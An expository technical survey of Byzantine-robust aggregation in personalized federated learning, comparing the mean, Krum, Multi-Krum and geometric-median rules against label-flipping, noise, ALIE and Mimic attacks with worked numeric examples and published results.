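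Softmax regression is also just a head on fixed features, and clients with personal heads never send the head. The disturbance to the shared layers depends on $w_y - w_{y'}$ and $J$, which have no fixed limit in a neural network. But if the malicious client's head compensates for an exchange of labels, its gradient for $\phi$ is the same as with true labels. $A$ is then no larger than $\xi$, as long as the malicious client's images are no more unusual than those of the honest clients.

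The experiments used ten clients, one malicious, and compared the mean with four defenses. Trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter, centered clipping limits how far one client can pull the result, FABA removes the messages furthest from the average, and LFighter discards the smaller and denser cluster of gradients. The experiments did not include Krum or the geometric median. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for a small network on MNIST when the malicious client changes every label $b$ to $9-b$. A smaller $\beta$ means the classes are more unevenly divided among clients.

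| $\beta$ | Mean | Centered clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.15 | 93.82 | 94.23 | 94.37 | 93.71 |
| 1 | 94.24 | 94.01 | 94.14 | 94.33 | 92.73 |
| 0.1 | 83.27 | 83.05 | 94.26 | 94.49 | 80.54 |
| 0.05 | 85.73 | 89.50 | 93.84 | 93.74 | 81.06 |
| 0.03 | 83.12 | 81.52 | 74.37 | 93.96 | 75.14 |
| 0.01 | 85.05 | 82.78 | 77.31 | 81.62 | 72.58 |
| 0.01, no flipped labels | 94.56 | 91.64 | 86.78 | 86.81 | 80.08 |

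With all labels flipped, the mean is the most accurate rule only at the most extreme setting, $\beta = 0.01$. At $\beta = 0.03$ it is almost 11 points behind LFighter. The mean does better at $\beta = 0.01$ because it starts from a higher accuracy, since the other rules discard or weaken honest clients with unusual data. It isn't especially resistant to wrong labels, as the attack lowers the mean's accuracy by 9.5 points, at least as much as any other rule's (last row).

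The division of the data probably contributes to this. In the experiments with one class per client, the malicious client has the only examples of its class. If a defense removed that client, the shared model would never learn the class and would misclassify about a tenth of the test images. Personalized clients are tested only on their own classes, so they wouldn't lose this accuracy.

### When poisoned data is as strong as arbitrary messages

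Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) show in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that an attacker who can only choose its training data can do as much harm as one that sends arbitrary gradients. This seems to contradict the case for the mean. Their personalization differs from FedRep's. Each client has a complete model $\theta_i$, and a penalty such as $\lambda\|\bar\theta-\theta_i\|^2$ keeps it close to a common model $\bar\theta$. The client sends the server the gradient of this penalty.

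The theorem requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and fixed data for the other clients. It also requires that any client with enough honest data ends up with the model it wants, whatever the others do. Under these conditions, an attacker can steer $\bar\theta$ to a given target with converging gradients if and only if it can bring $\bar\theta$ arbitrarily close to that target with a fabricated dataset. The proof uses an intermediate attack in which the client always reports the same false model. A converging gradient attack has the same final effect as reporting some false model, and ordinary training produces that false model when the client has a large enough dataset labeled by it.

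In the earlier example, nine clients send $1$ and an attacker sends $-59$, which makes the mean $-5$. With the squared penalty, the best common model is the average of the personal models, so the attacker needs a personal model of $-59$ to get the same result, provided the other models stay at $1$. For the rule $y = \theta x$, it can train toward that model by labeling each input $x$ with $-59x$. If the loss sums the squared errors over 100 examples at $x = 1$, and $\lambda = 1$, the attacker's model settles at about $-58.5$.

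The attacker here invents inputs, labels and the number of examples, and its labels can be any numbers. In the experiments of Peng and colleagues, the attacker keeps its real images and chooses labels from ten class names. The two results don't conflict, because fabricated data can make $A$ arbitrarily large, and the bound $\delta^2A^2$ for the mean then gives no guarantee. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which extends the work to networks without a server, states that its limit on $A$ fails for general data poisoning. The 2024 conference paper had cited Farhadkhani and colleagues as showing that label poisoning is essentially equivalent to sending arbitrary models. The theorem doesn't establish that, and the longer version of the paper omits the sentence.

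Farhadkhani and colleagues also found a simple protection, which is to make the penalty grow with the distance instead of its square. The gradient that a client can plausibly send then has a length of at most $\lambda$, however extreme its data. In their experiments this kept attackers from steering the model at will, and they relate this protection to the robustness of the geometric median.

The theorem doesn't cover FedRep, which has no such penalty and trains a non-convex network, but the linear example with weight $s$ gives a similar result. Two attackers could not displace an honest feature when their labels were on the same scale as everyone else's, but they could when they doubled that scale. Class names have no scale to increase, so an attacker limited to them has to rely on the number of malicious clients or on the choice of which images get which label.

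## How Krum chooses one client's update

A server that uses Krum picks the update that lies closest to its neighbors and discards the rest, instead of averaging them all. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) introduced the rule in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* and named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. They designed it for training in which every client sends one gradient per round, but a server can apply it to any list of vectors, including the copies of the shared layers in BR-MTRL. All clients start a round from the same $\phi^{t-1}$, so the distance between two clients' copies equals the distance between the changes they made.

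### The score

In each round, the server takes three steps:

1. It computes the distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update $u_i$, it finds the set $\mathcal{N}_i$ of the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to it and adds up the squared distances:
$$s(i) = \sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i}\|u_i-u_j\|^2 .$$
3. It outputs the update with the lowest score. If several updates tie, it takes the one from the client with the smallest number.

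BR-MTRL sums the distances without squaring them, so a single distant neighbor raises the score less.

Each score counts the $n-f-2$ nearest updates and leaves out the $f+1$ furthest. For an honest update, there are $n-f-1$ other honest updates, one more than the score counts, so at least one of them is left out. Every neighbor, malicious or not, is at least as close as that honest update, which keeps honest scores low whatever the attackers send. Krum can choose a malicious update only if its score is at least as low, and at least $n-2f-2$ of that update's neighbors are honest. If $n \ge 2f+3$, it has at least one honest neighbor, so Krum cannot choose a malicious update that lies far from all honest ones.

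The server computes $n(n-1)/2$ distances, and the total cost grows like $n^2(p+\log n)$ for $n$ clients and $p$ parameters. With 20 clients and a million shared parameters, the distances require 190 million squared differences, while the mean requires 20 million additions. That is still little work for a server. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, measured about 7 milliseconds per round for ten clients and a network of roughly 10,000 parameters.

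Knowing $f$ is harder because the number of malicious clients in a random sample varies, but the server has to fix a value in advance. A high value is safer, but it leaves fewer neighbors to compare and weakens the guarantee below.

### Seven clients

Suppose each update is a single number, $n=7$, and $f=2$, the largest number of malicious clients that the condition allows. The honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0, and the malicious ones send 10 and 12. Each score is the sum of three squared distances. For 1.3, the neighbors are 1.1, 1.0 and 1.6, so the score is $0.04+0.09+0.09=0.22$.

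| Update | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 1.46 | 138.56 | 212.16 |

Krum picks 1.3, close to the honest mean of 1.4. The plain mean of all seven is 4.14.

Krum's score leaves out distant updates. If it counted all of them, the server would choose the update nearest to the overall mean, which two attackers could exploit together. One could send 100 to pull the mean up to 17.8, and the other could send 17.8. The server would then choose 17.8, whereas Krum would still choose 1.3.

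If both attackers instead send 0.9, the honest client at 1.0 scores 0.03, the attackers score 0.05 each, and Krum picks 1.0. The plain mean is 1.26, much closer to 1.4. The attackers pull Krum's output further than the mean even though Krum picks neither of their updates, because those updates are close to the lower end of the honest range and so reduce the score of the honest client there.

Without squaring the distances, the honest update 1.0 and both malicious updates in this example tie with a score of 0.3, and the order of the clients decides which update everybody receives. If the malicious values are 10 and 12, the updates 1.1 and 1.3 also tie without squaring. Exact ties are unlikely with a million parameters, but Krum can still choose a different client depending on whether the distances are squared.

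### The guarantee and its conditions

Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest clients draw their gradients independently from one distribution, whose mean $g$ is the true gradient. Let $S$ be the typical (root-mean-square) distance of an honest gradient from $g$. If $n\ge 2f+3$ and

$$\eta\,S < \|g\|, \qquad \eta^2 = 2(n-f)+\frac{2f\,\big[(f+1)(n-f-1)-1\big]}{n-2f-2},$$

then Krum's output points in a useful direction on average:

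$$\langle \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Krum}],\,g\rangle \ \ge\ \left(1-\frac{\eta S}{\|g\|}\right)\|g\|^2 > 0 .$$

They also bound how widely the output can vary. With suitably decreasing step sizes and some conditions on the loss, training reaches a region where the gradient's norm is at most about $\eta S$. Inside that region, malicious updates can pass for random variation among the honest clients' updates, and the theorem doesn't guarantee further progress.

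The condition on $S$ is demanding. For $n=20$ and $f=4$, $\eta$ is about 9.5, so the true gradient must be nearly ten times as long as a typical honest deviation. If the server sets $f=8$ to be safe, $\eta$ rises to 28. In the running example from the section on noise, honest copies are 5 apart, which puts each about 3.5 from their mean. Even with $f=4$, the guarantee would require an average update longer than 34, but honest updates in that example are estimated to be no longer than 5. The bound is probably loose, since the formula gives 6.3 for 20 clients even with no attackers, and Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether a smaller factor would suffice.

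Clients can reduce $S$ by computing each gradient on more examples, but this helps only if they all draw from the same distribution. When one client has pictures of cats and trucks and another has pictures of dogs and ships, their gradients differ no matter how many pictures they use, and the assumption of a common distribution fails. FedRep clients also send the result of a whole epoch of training, not one gradient, so the theorem doesn't directly cover BR-MTRL even with identical data.

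### Scores under noise, ALIE and Mimic

The distances calculated earlier show how Krum would respond to each of the four attacks. With $n=20$ and $f=4$, each client's score is the sum of 14 squared distances. These calculations treat all honest copies as equally far apart.

| Attack | Score of an honest copy | Score of a malicious copy | Krum outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, $\sigma=0.1$ | 350 | about 140,000 | an honest copy |
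| Noise, $\sigma=0.005$ | 350 | 700 | an honest copy |
| ALIE, $z=0.39$ | 308 | 158 | the ALIE copy |
| Mimic | 350 (250 for the copied client) | 250 | the copied client's update |

Against independent noise Krum is close to ideal. Even the weak noise, which hardly affects the mean, doubles a copy's score.

Against ALIE, Krum chooses the attackers' vector. This does little harm in a single round, because the ALIE vector lies about 1.4 from the honest mean, while a typical honest copy lies 3.5 away. But the attackers can shift in the same direction every round, and Krum applies the full shift of 1.4, while the mean applies only a fifth of it. After 100 rounds without correction, the shared layers would be off by nearly 140 under Krum, compared with 27 under the mean. In tests by Baruch and colleagues, the mean also withstood ALIE better than Krum did.

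With Mimic, attackers choose which honest client trains the shared layers by copying its update. The copies give that client four neighbors at distance zero, so Krum selects it even if it is up to 5.9 from the other honest clients, who are 5 from each other. The attackers can therefore pick a client with somewhat unusual data and have its update replace everyone else's, round after round.

### The price of choosing one

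Krum loses the benefit of averaging even when every client is honest, because each round it keeps one client's update and discards the rest. In the running example, a single copy is 3.5 from the point around which honest copies scatter, while the mean of 20 copies is about 0.8 from it. In personalized training, every client must then fit its head to a $\phi$ that was trained in that round on only one client's data, which may contain only cats and trucks.

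Krum doesn't choose all honest clients equally often. In the seven-client example, the honest client at 2.0 has a score almost seven times the chosen client's. If its data keep its updates in that position, Krum will never choose it. The shared layers then never learn directly from the clients that differ most from the rest, even though those clients may hold the only examples of some feature.

### Multi-Krum

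As a partial remedy, Blanchard and colleagues suggested selecting $m$ updates and averaging them. In their version, the server runs Krum, removes the selected update from the list and repeats until it has $m$ updates, which takes $m$ times as much computation. The version now usually called Multi-Krum computes the scores once and averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. A common choice is $m=n-f$, the number of honest clients.

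With malicious values of 10 and 12, the five lowest scores in the seven-client example belong to the five honest clients, and Multi-Krum returns their mean, 1.4. With both malicious values at 0.9, it discards the honest 1.6 and 2.0, keeps 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and returns 1.04, which is hardly better than Krum's result. Multi-Krum recovers most of the benefit of averaging, but like Krum, it favors updates that are close to one another.

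Blanchard and colleagues left open whether scoring only once is safe. In *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues present what they call the first proof that it is, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a related property for a slightly altered Multi-Krum. Bareilles and colleagues bound the worst squared distance between the output and the honest mean, as a multiple of the honest updates' variance. For $n=20$ and $f=4$, their formulas put this multiple between 1.3 and 7.8 for Krum and between 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum with $m=16$. The ranges overlap, so the theory doesn't yet show which rule has the better worst case, and the argument for using Multi-Krum in practice relies on experiments.

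### Identical data, half the clients malicious

In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) trained one common model with ten clients, all of whom took part in every round. They divided the images among the clients evenly and at random, so the experiment does not test heterogeneous data. Five clients turned malicious in round 15 of 50. The malicious clients either added noise with mean 0.25 and variance 1 to every parameter or changed each label $b$ to $9-b$. The figures are percentage accuracies, averaged over the rounds after the attack began and over three runs.

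| Rule | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, flipped labels | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, noise | MNIST, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 67.31 | 12.21 | 31.78 | 98.43 | 11.68 | 36.71 |
| Krum | 60.31 | 59.00 | 60.18 | 97.57 | 97.48 | 48.69 |
| Multi-Krum | 66.64 | 65.37 | 65.06 | 98.48 | 98.31 | 49.82 |

Both Krum rules remove the noise almost completely, even though having five malicious clients out of ten violates $n\ge 2f+3$. With $f=5$, each client's score depends only on its three nearest neighbors. A malicious client has four malicious companions, so all three of its neighbors can be malicious. Clients that flip labels in the same way can exploit this because their updates are similar, whereas noisy updates lie too far from one another to benefit.

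On MNIST, Krum's accuracy under flipped labels is almost exactly half of what it reaches without an attack. The flip changes the label of all ten classes, so a model trained on the flipped labels would be wrong nearly every time. If Krum picked such a model in every other round, its accuracy would average about half its normal level, and the accuracy curve does jump sharply from round to round. Accuracy also halves on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures (from 86.2% to 43.2%). It does not halve on CIFAR-10, and Kritharakis and colleagues do not explain why.

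### More or fewer attackers, mild or strong skew

In *FedGreed*, Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025) varied both the share of malicious clients and the heterogeneity of the data. They again trained one common model for 50 rounds, with all ten clients participating in every round. Three, five or eight malicious clients attacked from round 10, using weaker noise (mean and variance 0.1). The parameter $a$ controls how unevenly the classes are divided among clients, with $a=1$ for a mild skew and $a=0.1$ for a strong one. The table gives average accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The figures without an attack come from the runs listed under three malicious clients.

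| Rule and skew | No attack | Noise, 3 of 10 | Noise, 5 of 10 | Flipped labels, 3 of 10 | Flipped labels, 5 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, mild | 65.26 | 10.98 | 10.79 | 53.84 | 30.87 |
| Krum, mild | 44.32 | 52.51 | 46.73 | 34.44 | 9.67 |
| Multi-Krum, mild | 64.26 | 63.36 | 10.96 | 49.72 | 22.65 |
| Mean, strong | 49.54 | 10.09 | 10.64 | 34.83 | 25.76 |
| Krum, strong | 19.77 | 15.95 | 18.87 | 16.39 | 19.10 |
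| Multi-Krum, strong | 50.89 | 23.83 | 16.16 | 23.20 | 20.69 |

In the column without an attack, Krum trails the mean by 21 points under a mild skew and by 30 under a strong one because it chooses only one update. With identical data, the gap in the clustering experiments was 7 points. Multi-Krum seems to lose nothing relative to the mean, but these figures are weak evidence of that. Kritharakis and colleagues set $f$ to the actual number of attackers and let Multi-Krum keep as many updates as there were honest clients. If they did so in the runs without an attack, Multi-Krum averaged all ten updates, which is the same as taking the mean.

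With noise, the mean is no more accurate than guessing among ten classes. With three attackers and a mild skew, Multi-Krum loses less than a point of accuracy. With five, it falls to 11% on CIFAR-10 while Krum stays at 47%, probably because Multi-Krum averages five updates and a single noisy one can ruin the model, whereas Krum needs to find only one honest update. But in the same setting, Multi-Krum stayed at 87% on Fashion-MNIST and 98% on MNIST. Oddly, Krum is more accurate with noise than without it, which may be due to the different value of $f$ or to which clients it happened to choose.

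When attackers flip labels, the plain mean beats both Krum and Multi-Krum in all four CIFAR-10 settings. This agrees with the argument by Peng, Li and Ling that the mean can be the better choice against label flipping when clients' data differ, but the mean doesn't always win. On MNIST with a mild skew and five attackers, Krum reached 94%, the mean 67% and Multi-Krum 39%.

The runs with eight malicious clients don't really test Krum. In those runs the number of neighbors, $n-f-2$, is zero, so every update has a score of zero and the rule as defined gives no basis for choosing one.

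In both papers, Kritharakis and colleagues propose alternatives to Krum that rank clients by their loss on trusted data held by the server. They took these data from the same test sets that they used to measure accuracy, though they used different images. This gives their methods an advantage over Krum, which doesn't use trusted data, but it is less of a concern when they compare Krum with the mean. All these experiments also include the final layer when computing distances between updates, whereas a server with personalized clients compares only the shared layers.

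### When honest updates form several clusters

Tripathi and colleagues used 100 clients with strongly skewed CIFAR-10 data ($0.1$ on the same scale) and sampled ten per round. With two attackers, Krum's accuracy, averaged over all rounds, was between 26.4% and 27.8% under each of six attacks, compared with 26.8% without any attack. Multi-Krum reached 51.7% without an attack, and the trimmed mean reached 55.2%. Because the attackers made almost no difference, Krum's low accuracy must come mainly from its selection of one client's update.

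Tripathi and colleagues argue that honest updates form several clusters when clients hold different classes, and that Krum switches between these clusters. Suppose five clients send 0 and five send 10, and the server assumes $f=2$. Krum then scores each update by summing the squared distances to its six nearest neighbors. Four of these are at distance 0 and two are at distance 10, so every score is 200. Small random differences between updates then decide whether the server uses an update near 0 or near 10 in a given round, and it can never choose the mean of 5. Krum's accuracy swings markedly under some attacks, which fits this account, but Tripathi and colleagues did not count which clients Krum chose.

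Clusters also leave a gap in the middle that attackers can occupy. Let four honest clients send $(0,0)$, four send $(10,0)$, and two attackers send $(5,h)$. An honest update scores $150+2h^2$ and a malicious one scores $125+5h^2$, so Krum chooses a malicious update for any $h$ up to about 2.9. The attackers can therefore move the model along the second coordinate, where every honest update is zero, by more than a quarter of the distance between the clusters. If all eight honest clients had sent the same vector, their scores would be zero and the attackers could not have moved the model.

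Tripathi and colleagues propose projecting the updates onto the main directions of earlier rounds, where honest updates should lie closer together, and then computing Krum's scores. This method's accuracy was well above Krum's in all seven settings but below Multi-Krum's in six of them.

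## How the geometric median limits each client's pull

The *geometric median* of the updates $u_1,\dots,u_n$ is the point $z$ with the smallest sum of distances to all of them:

$$\mathrm{GM}(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\arg\min_z\ \sum_{i=1}^n\|z-u_i\| .$$

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the clients' updates. If the distances were squared, that point would be the ordinary mean. The median can lie anywhere among the updates, whereas Krum must return one of them. Computing the median also doesn't require knowing $f$.

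### The balance condition

At the minimum, the gradient of the sum is zero. The gradient of a distance is a vector of length 1, so if $z$ doesn't coincide with any update,

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{u_i-z}{\|u_i-z\|}=0 .$$

Each client pulls $z$ towards its own update with strength 1, and these pulls cancel at the geometric median. The mean satisfies $\sum_i (u_i-z)=0$ instead, so each client's pull grows with its update's distance from $z$. An attacker who sends an update a thousand times further away therefore pulls the mean a thousand times harder, while its pull on the median still has strength 1. If $z$ coincides with one client's update, that client can pull in any direction with strength up to 1, so the other clients' pulls must add up to a vector of length at most 1.

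For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median. In the seven-client example used for Krum, it is 1.6 when the two attackers send 10 and 12, because three clients pull in each direction. It would still be 1.6 if they each sent a million. When both attackers send 0.9, it is 1.1. The honest mean is 1.4, so the median is off by 0.2 in the first attack and 0.3 in the second, while Krum is off by 0.1 and 0.4.

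Fed+, a personalized method described in *Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning* (2020), penalizes the difference between each client's model and a common model. The common model is the mean if the penalty grows with the square of the distance between them, and approximately the geometric median if the penalty grows with the distance itself, apart from some smoothing near zero. Farhadkhani and colleagues made the same change from squared distance to distance to limit the effect of poisoned data.

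### Why the limit is one half

Suppose all honest updates lie within a distance $R$ of some point $c$, and the median lies further than $R$ from $c$, at a distance $D$. Every honest client then pulls it at least partly back towards $c$, with a strength of at least $\sqrt{1-R^2/D^2}$ in that direction. The $f$ attackers can pull it away with a total strength of at most $f$. The pulls can balance only if $(n-f)\sqrt{1-R^2/D^2}\le f$, which means

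$$D\ \le\ \frac{n-f}{\sqrt{n(n-2f)}}\;R .$$

For $n=20$, the factor is 1.03 with four attackers and 1.74 with nine, and with ten there is no bound. If ten honest clients send one vector and ten attackers send another, every point on the segment between them has the same sum of distances to the 20 vectors. With an eleventh attacker, the median moves to the attackers' vector. The *breakdown point*, the smallest malicious share at which attackers can move the output arbitrarily far, is therefore one half.

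The share is measured among the clients sampled in a round. If the server weights clients by their number of examples, the share is a fraction of the total weight instead, and an attacker can exert a pull greater than 1 by overstating its number of examples.

### Weiszfeld's iteration

No formula gives the geometric median directly. The balance condition can be rearranged to express $z$ as a weighted mean of the updates, in which each client's weight is one divided by its distance from $z$. Those weights depend on the unknown $z$, so the server starts with a guess and improves it repeatedly. This is Weiszfeld's classical algorithm. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, use a slightly smoothed version in their method RFA:

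1. Start from a point $z^{(0)}$, for instance the mean.
2. Compute each client's distance from the current point and give it the weight
$$\beta_i=\frac{\alpha_i}{\max(\nu,\ \|z^{(t)}-u_i\|)},$$
where $\alpha_i$ is the client's share of the training examples.
3. Move to the weighted mean $z^{(t+1)}=\sum_i\beta_iu_i\,/\sum_i\beta_i$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The small number $\nu$ prevents division by zero when the current point lands on an update. It replaces the sharp tip of the distance function at zero with a parabola, which changes the average distance being minimized by at most $\nu/2$. Pillutla and colleagues set $\nu=10^{-6}$ and prove that no step increases the smoothed average. Their bound on the remaining error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of steps, but in their tests three to five steps were enough for a good result. They used three, as did *FedSECA* (2024)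 when it tested the rule as a baseline.

For the seven values with attackers at 10 and 12, the iteration starts at the mean of 4.14 and moves to 2.75, 2.06 and 1.93. These three steps remove most of the attackers' effect but don't reach the median of 1.6. The third step is short because it starts at 2.06, so close to the update at 2.0 that this update gets about three quarters of the total weight. This slowdown is much less of a problem with many parameters, because the median usually isn't close to any single update.

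### What RFA protects and what it tested

RFA uses weighted means because they work with *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only an average of the clients' updates. Each step needs one such average, so three steps triple the communication. But the clients compute their own weights $\beta_i$, so a client that lies about its distance can give itself a huge weight. Pillutla and colleagues therefore don't allow for fully Byzantine clients. They assume that a client may send an arbitrary update but computes its weight honestly. A server that sees every update can compute the distances itself and doesn't need this assumption.

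The RFA experiments used handwritten characters from 1,000 writers and next-letter prediction in Shakespeare's plays, with each of 628 roles as a client. Corrupted clients trained on negatives of their images or on reversed text. RFA was more accurate than FedAvg with a linear model, but the two did about equally well with neural networks. In a stronger attack, the corrupted clients chose their updates so that the mean became the negative of what it would otherwise have been. FedAvg then diverged in nearly every setting, but RFA still converged.

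Their convergence theorem covers least-squares regression when all clients draw from the same distribution. In a later poster, also titled *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2022) extended the bound to clients with different data, which adds a term for heterogeneity that more rounds don't reduce. They suggest personalizing parts of the model as a remedy, but the theorem still concerns one common model.

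### How far attackers can move it

The balance condition also gives an estimate of the median's shift in a large network. Let the honest updates be $u_i=c+r\,e_i$, where $c$ is their common centre, $r$ is their distance from it, and the directions $e_i$ have length 1. With a million parameters, independent directions are almost perpendicular to one another. If the median is at $c+\delta$, with $\delta$ much shorter than $r$, an honest client's distance from it is still close to $r$, and its pull is about $e_i-\delta/r$. Let $p_j$ be the pull of malicious client $j$. The balance condition becomes

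$$\sum_{\text{honest}}e_i-\frac{(n-f)\,\delta}{r}+\sum_{\text{malicious}}p_j\approx 0,$$

and therefore

$$\delta\approx\frac{r}{n-f}\sum_{\text{honest}}e_i+\frac{r}{n-f}\sum_{\text{malicious}}p_j .$$

The first term is the distance of the honest mean from $c$, which is there without any attack. The second is the shift that the attackers cause. If they send strong independent noise, their pulls are perpendicular and add up to a length of $\sqrt f$. If they all pull in the same direction, the length is $f$. The shifts are thus about

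$$\frac{r\sqrt f}{n-f}\quad\text{for independent noise}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{rf}{n-f}\quad\text{for a joint pull.}$$

For $n=20$ and $f=4$, they are $r/8$ and $r/4$. Whenever Krum picks an honest update, its output lies about $r$ from the centre, even without attackers.

In the running example, honest copies are 5 apart, so $r$ is about 3.5. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ moves the mean by 10. Starting from that mean, Weiszfeld's iteration needs only three steps here, which reduce the shift to about 1.4, then 0.5 and then 0.44, which is $r/8$. The table compares the shifts that the four attacks from the section on noise cause in one round. For Krum, it gives the distance of the chosen update from the honest centre. All the figures are calculated, not measured.

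| Attack | Mean | Geometric median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, $\sigma=0.1$ | 10 | 0.44 | 3.5 |
| Noise, $\sigma=0.005$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| ALIE, $z=0.39$ | 0.27 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Mimic | 0.7 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The median does worse than the mean against ALIE and Mimic because a nearby attacker pulls it as hard as a distant one. If all attackers send the same vector at a distance $D$ from the honest mean, they move the mean by $fD/n$, and the median does better only when $D$ exceeds about $rn/(n-f)$. In the example, this threshold is 4.4, and the ALIE copies are only 1.4 from the honest mean. After 100 rounds of ALIE without correction, the shared layers would be off by about 90 under the median, more than under the mean but less than under Krum.

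### Where the estimate fails

The derivation assumes that the shift is small compared with $r$. When the attackers all pull in the same direction, perpendicular to the honest deviations, a more exact formula for the shift is $rf/\sqrt{(n-f)^2-f^2}$. With eight attackers among 20 clients, this gives $0.89r$ instead of $0.67r$. The shift grows without limit as the malicious share approaches one half.

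A more serious problem is that honest updates may not scatter evenly around one centre. Suppose nine honest clients send 0, seven send 10, and four attackers also send 10. Eleven of the 20 updates are then at 10, so the median and Krum both give 10, although the honest mean is 4.4. Without the attackers, the median would be 0, which doesn't reflect the seven clients at 10. The squared error with the attackers is about 1.3 times the variance of the honest updates, whereas the estimate of $r/4$ implies only a sixteenth of the variance. Toso and colleagues measure robustness by the largest possible ratio of squared error to variance over all sets of updates, and list Krum and the geometric median among the rules for which this ratio is bounded. The median's large estimated advantage over Krum depends on honest updates not forming clusters.

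Even when honest clients form clusters, the median can limit attackers more than Krum does. In the earlier example with four honest clients at $(0,0)$, four at $(10,0)$ and two attackers at $(5,h)$, the attackers could move Krum's output by up to 2.9 in the second coordinate. They can move the median by at most 1.3, however large $h$ is, because at that height the eight honest clients pull back with a combined strength of 2, which balances the pull of the two attackers.

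In *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) compare the rules by how well they approximate the geometric median of the honest updates alone. Since the server doesn't know which clients are honest, they judge an output against the medians of all subsets that could be the honest group. They prove that, by this measure, Krum's error has no upper limit. Their own algorithm takes the midpoint of a box built from these medians and the updates' trimmed ranges. Its approximation factor is $2\sqrt d$ for $d$ parameters, or 2,000 for a million parameters, so the guarantee is weak for large networks.

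### One median or one per layer

A server can treat all shared parameters as one long vector, as in the calculations above, or compute a separate median for each layer, as in BR-MTRL. With one median, each client has a single weight $\beta_i$ for the whole representation, so a client that sends an extreme value in one layer loses influence in all of them. With separate medians, a client can corrupt one layer and keep its normal influence in the others.

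Separate medians do, however, protect layers where honest clients differ little. Suppose honest updates have a spread of 3.5 over the whole representation but only 0.35 within one small layer. Under a single median, four attackers among 20 clients can direct their whole pull at that layer and move it by about $3.5/4=0.88$, two and a half times its honest spread. A separate median for that layer limits the shift to about $0.35/4=0.09$. Separate medians don't reduce the largest total shift, because the layers' squared spreads add up to $r^2$, so if the attackers pull together in every layer, the squared shifts add up to the same total under both methods. They do keep attackers from concentrating that shift where it might do the most harm.

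Separate medians can also give a client different weights in different layers, although the client trained those layers to work together. This probably matters little while honest clients have nearly equal weights. The high-dimensional estimate is also less reliable for a layer with few parameters, where independent noise vectors are not as close to perpendicular. If each group contained a single parameter, the rule would become the coordinate-wise median, which takes the ordinary median of each parameter.

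### When the same representation has different matrices

The distance between two feature matrices can be misleading, because personal heads can undo any rotation $Q$ that turns $B$ into $BQ$. Singh and Vaswani (2024), in *Byzantine Resilient and Fast Federated Few-Shot Learning*, give the simplest case, in which $B$ and $-B$ span the same subspace but are $2\sqrt k$ apart when $B$ has $k$ orthonormal columns. If one client sends $B$ and another sends $-B$, their mean is zero, which contains no information about that subspace, and a median of such matrices is equally meaningless.

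In FedRep, all clients start the round from the same representation, so their copies are at least roughly aligned. Singh and Vaswani needed a solution for the start of training, when each client computes its own estimate of the subspace from scratch. They compare *projection matrices* instead, since

$$(BQ)(BQ)^\top=BQQ^\top B^\top=BB^\top .$$

Their *Subspace Median* works as follows:

1. The server makes the columns of each received matrix orthonormal, in case a malicious client has sent something else.
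2. It computes the projection matrix $P_i=B_iB_i^\top$ for each client.
3. It writes each $P_i$ as one long vector and takes the geometric median.
4. It outputs the $B_i$ whose projection matrix is nearest to that median.

The last step is necessary because the median of projection matrices is generally not a projection matrix. As with Krum, the result is one client's matrix.

Singh and Vaswani prove that if fewer than 40% of clients are malicious and each honest estimate is very likely to lie within a distance $\delta$ of the true subspace, the output lies within $23\delta$ of it with high probability. They measure distance by $\|(I-BB^\top)B^*\|_F$, the size of the part of the true features $B^*$ that an estimate $B$ misses. This distance cannot exceed $\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the number of features, so with four features the guarantee is informative only if $\delta$ is below about 0.09,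 which requires the honest clients' own estimates to be good already.

After this start, each client fits the heads to its data and sends a gradient for the shared matrix. The server discards gradients above a size limit, computes the geometric median of the rest and uses it for one gradient step. All gradients refer to the same matrix, so rotations cause no ambiguity and the ordinary geometric median works. Singh and Vaswani prove that with noiseless labels, normally distributed inputs and fresh data in every step, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, down to any chosen accuracy.

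Averaging clients' estimates in small groups before taking the median makes each input to the median more accurate, but one malicious client can spoil its whole group, so the method tolerates fewer malicious clients. In simulations with 18 clients, two of them malicious, grouping reduced the average error at the start from 0.67 to 0.46. In the longer companion paper, Singh and Vaswani's *Byzantine-Resilient Federated PCA and Low Rank Column-wise Sensing* (2023), the Subspace Median had a maximum error of about 0.37 under two attacks. A method that started from a random matrix and took geometric medians at every step had an error of about 1.0, probably because honest clients' intermediate results were too far apart at first for a median to distinguish them from the attackers' results.

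These results don't transfer directly to FedRep, because in their setting every client has examples of all the tasks, and the attack-free data differ only by chance. A personalized client may have only its own task, and in the linear model with one output, it can learn only a single direction from that task, $B^*w_i^*$. Such a client can't estimate a subspace of several features alone, so the server would have no good estimates to take the median of.

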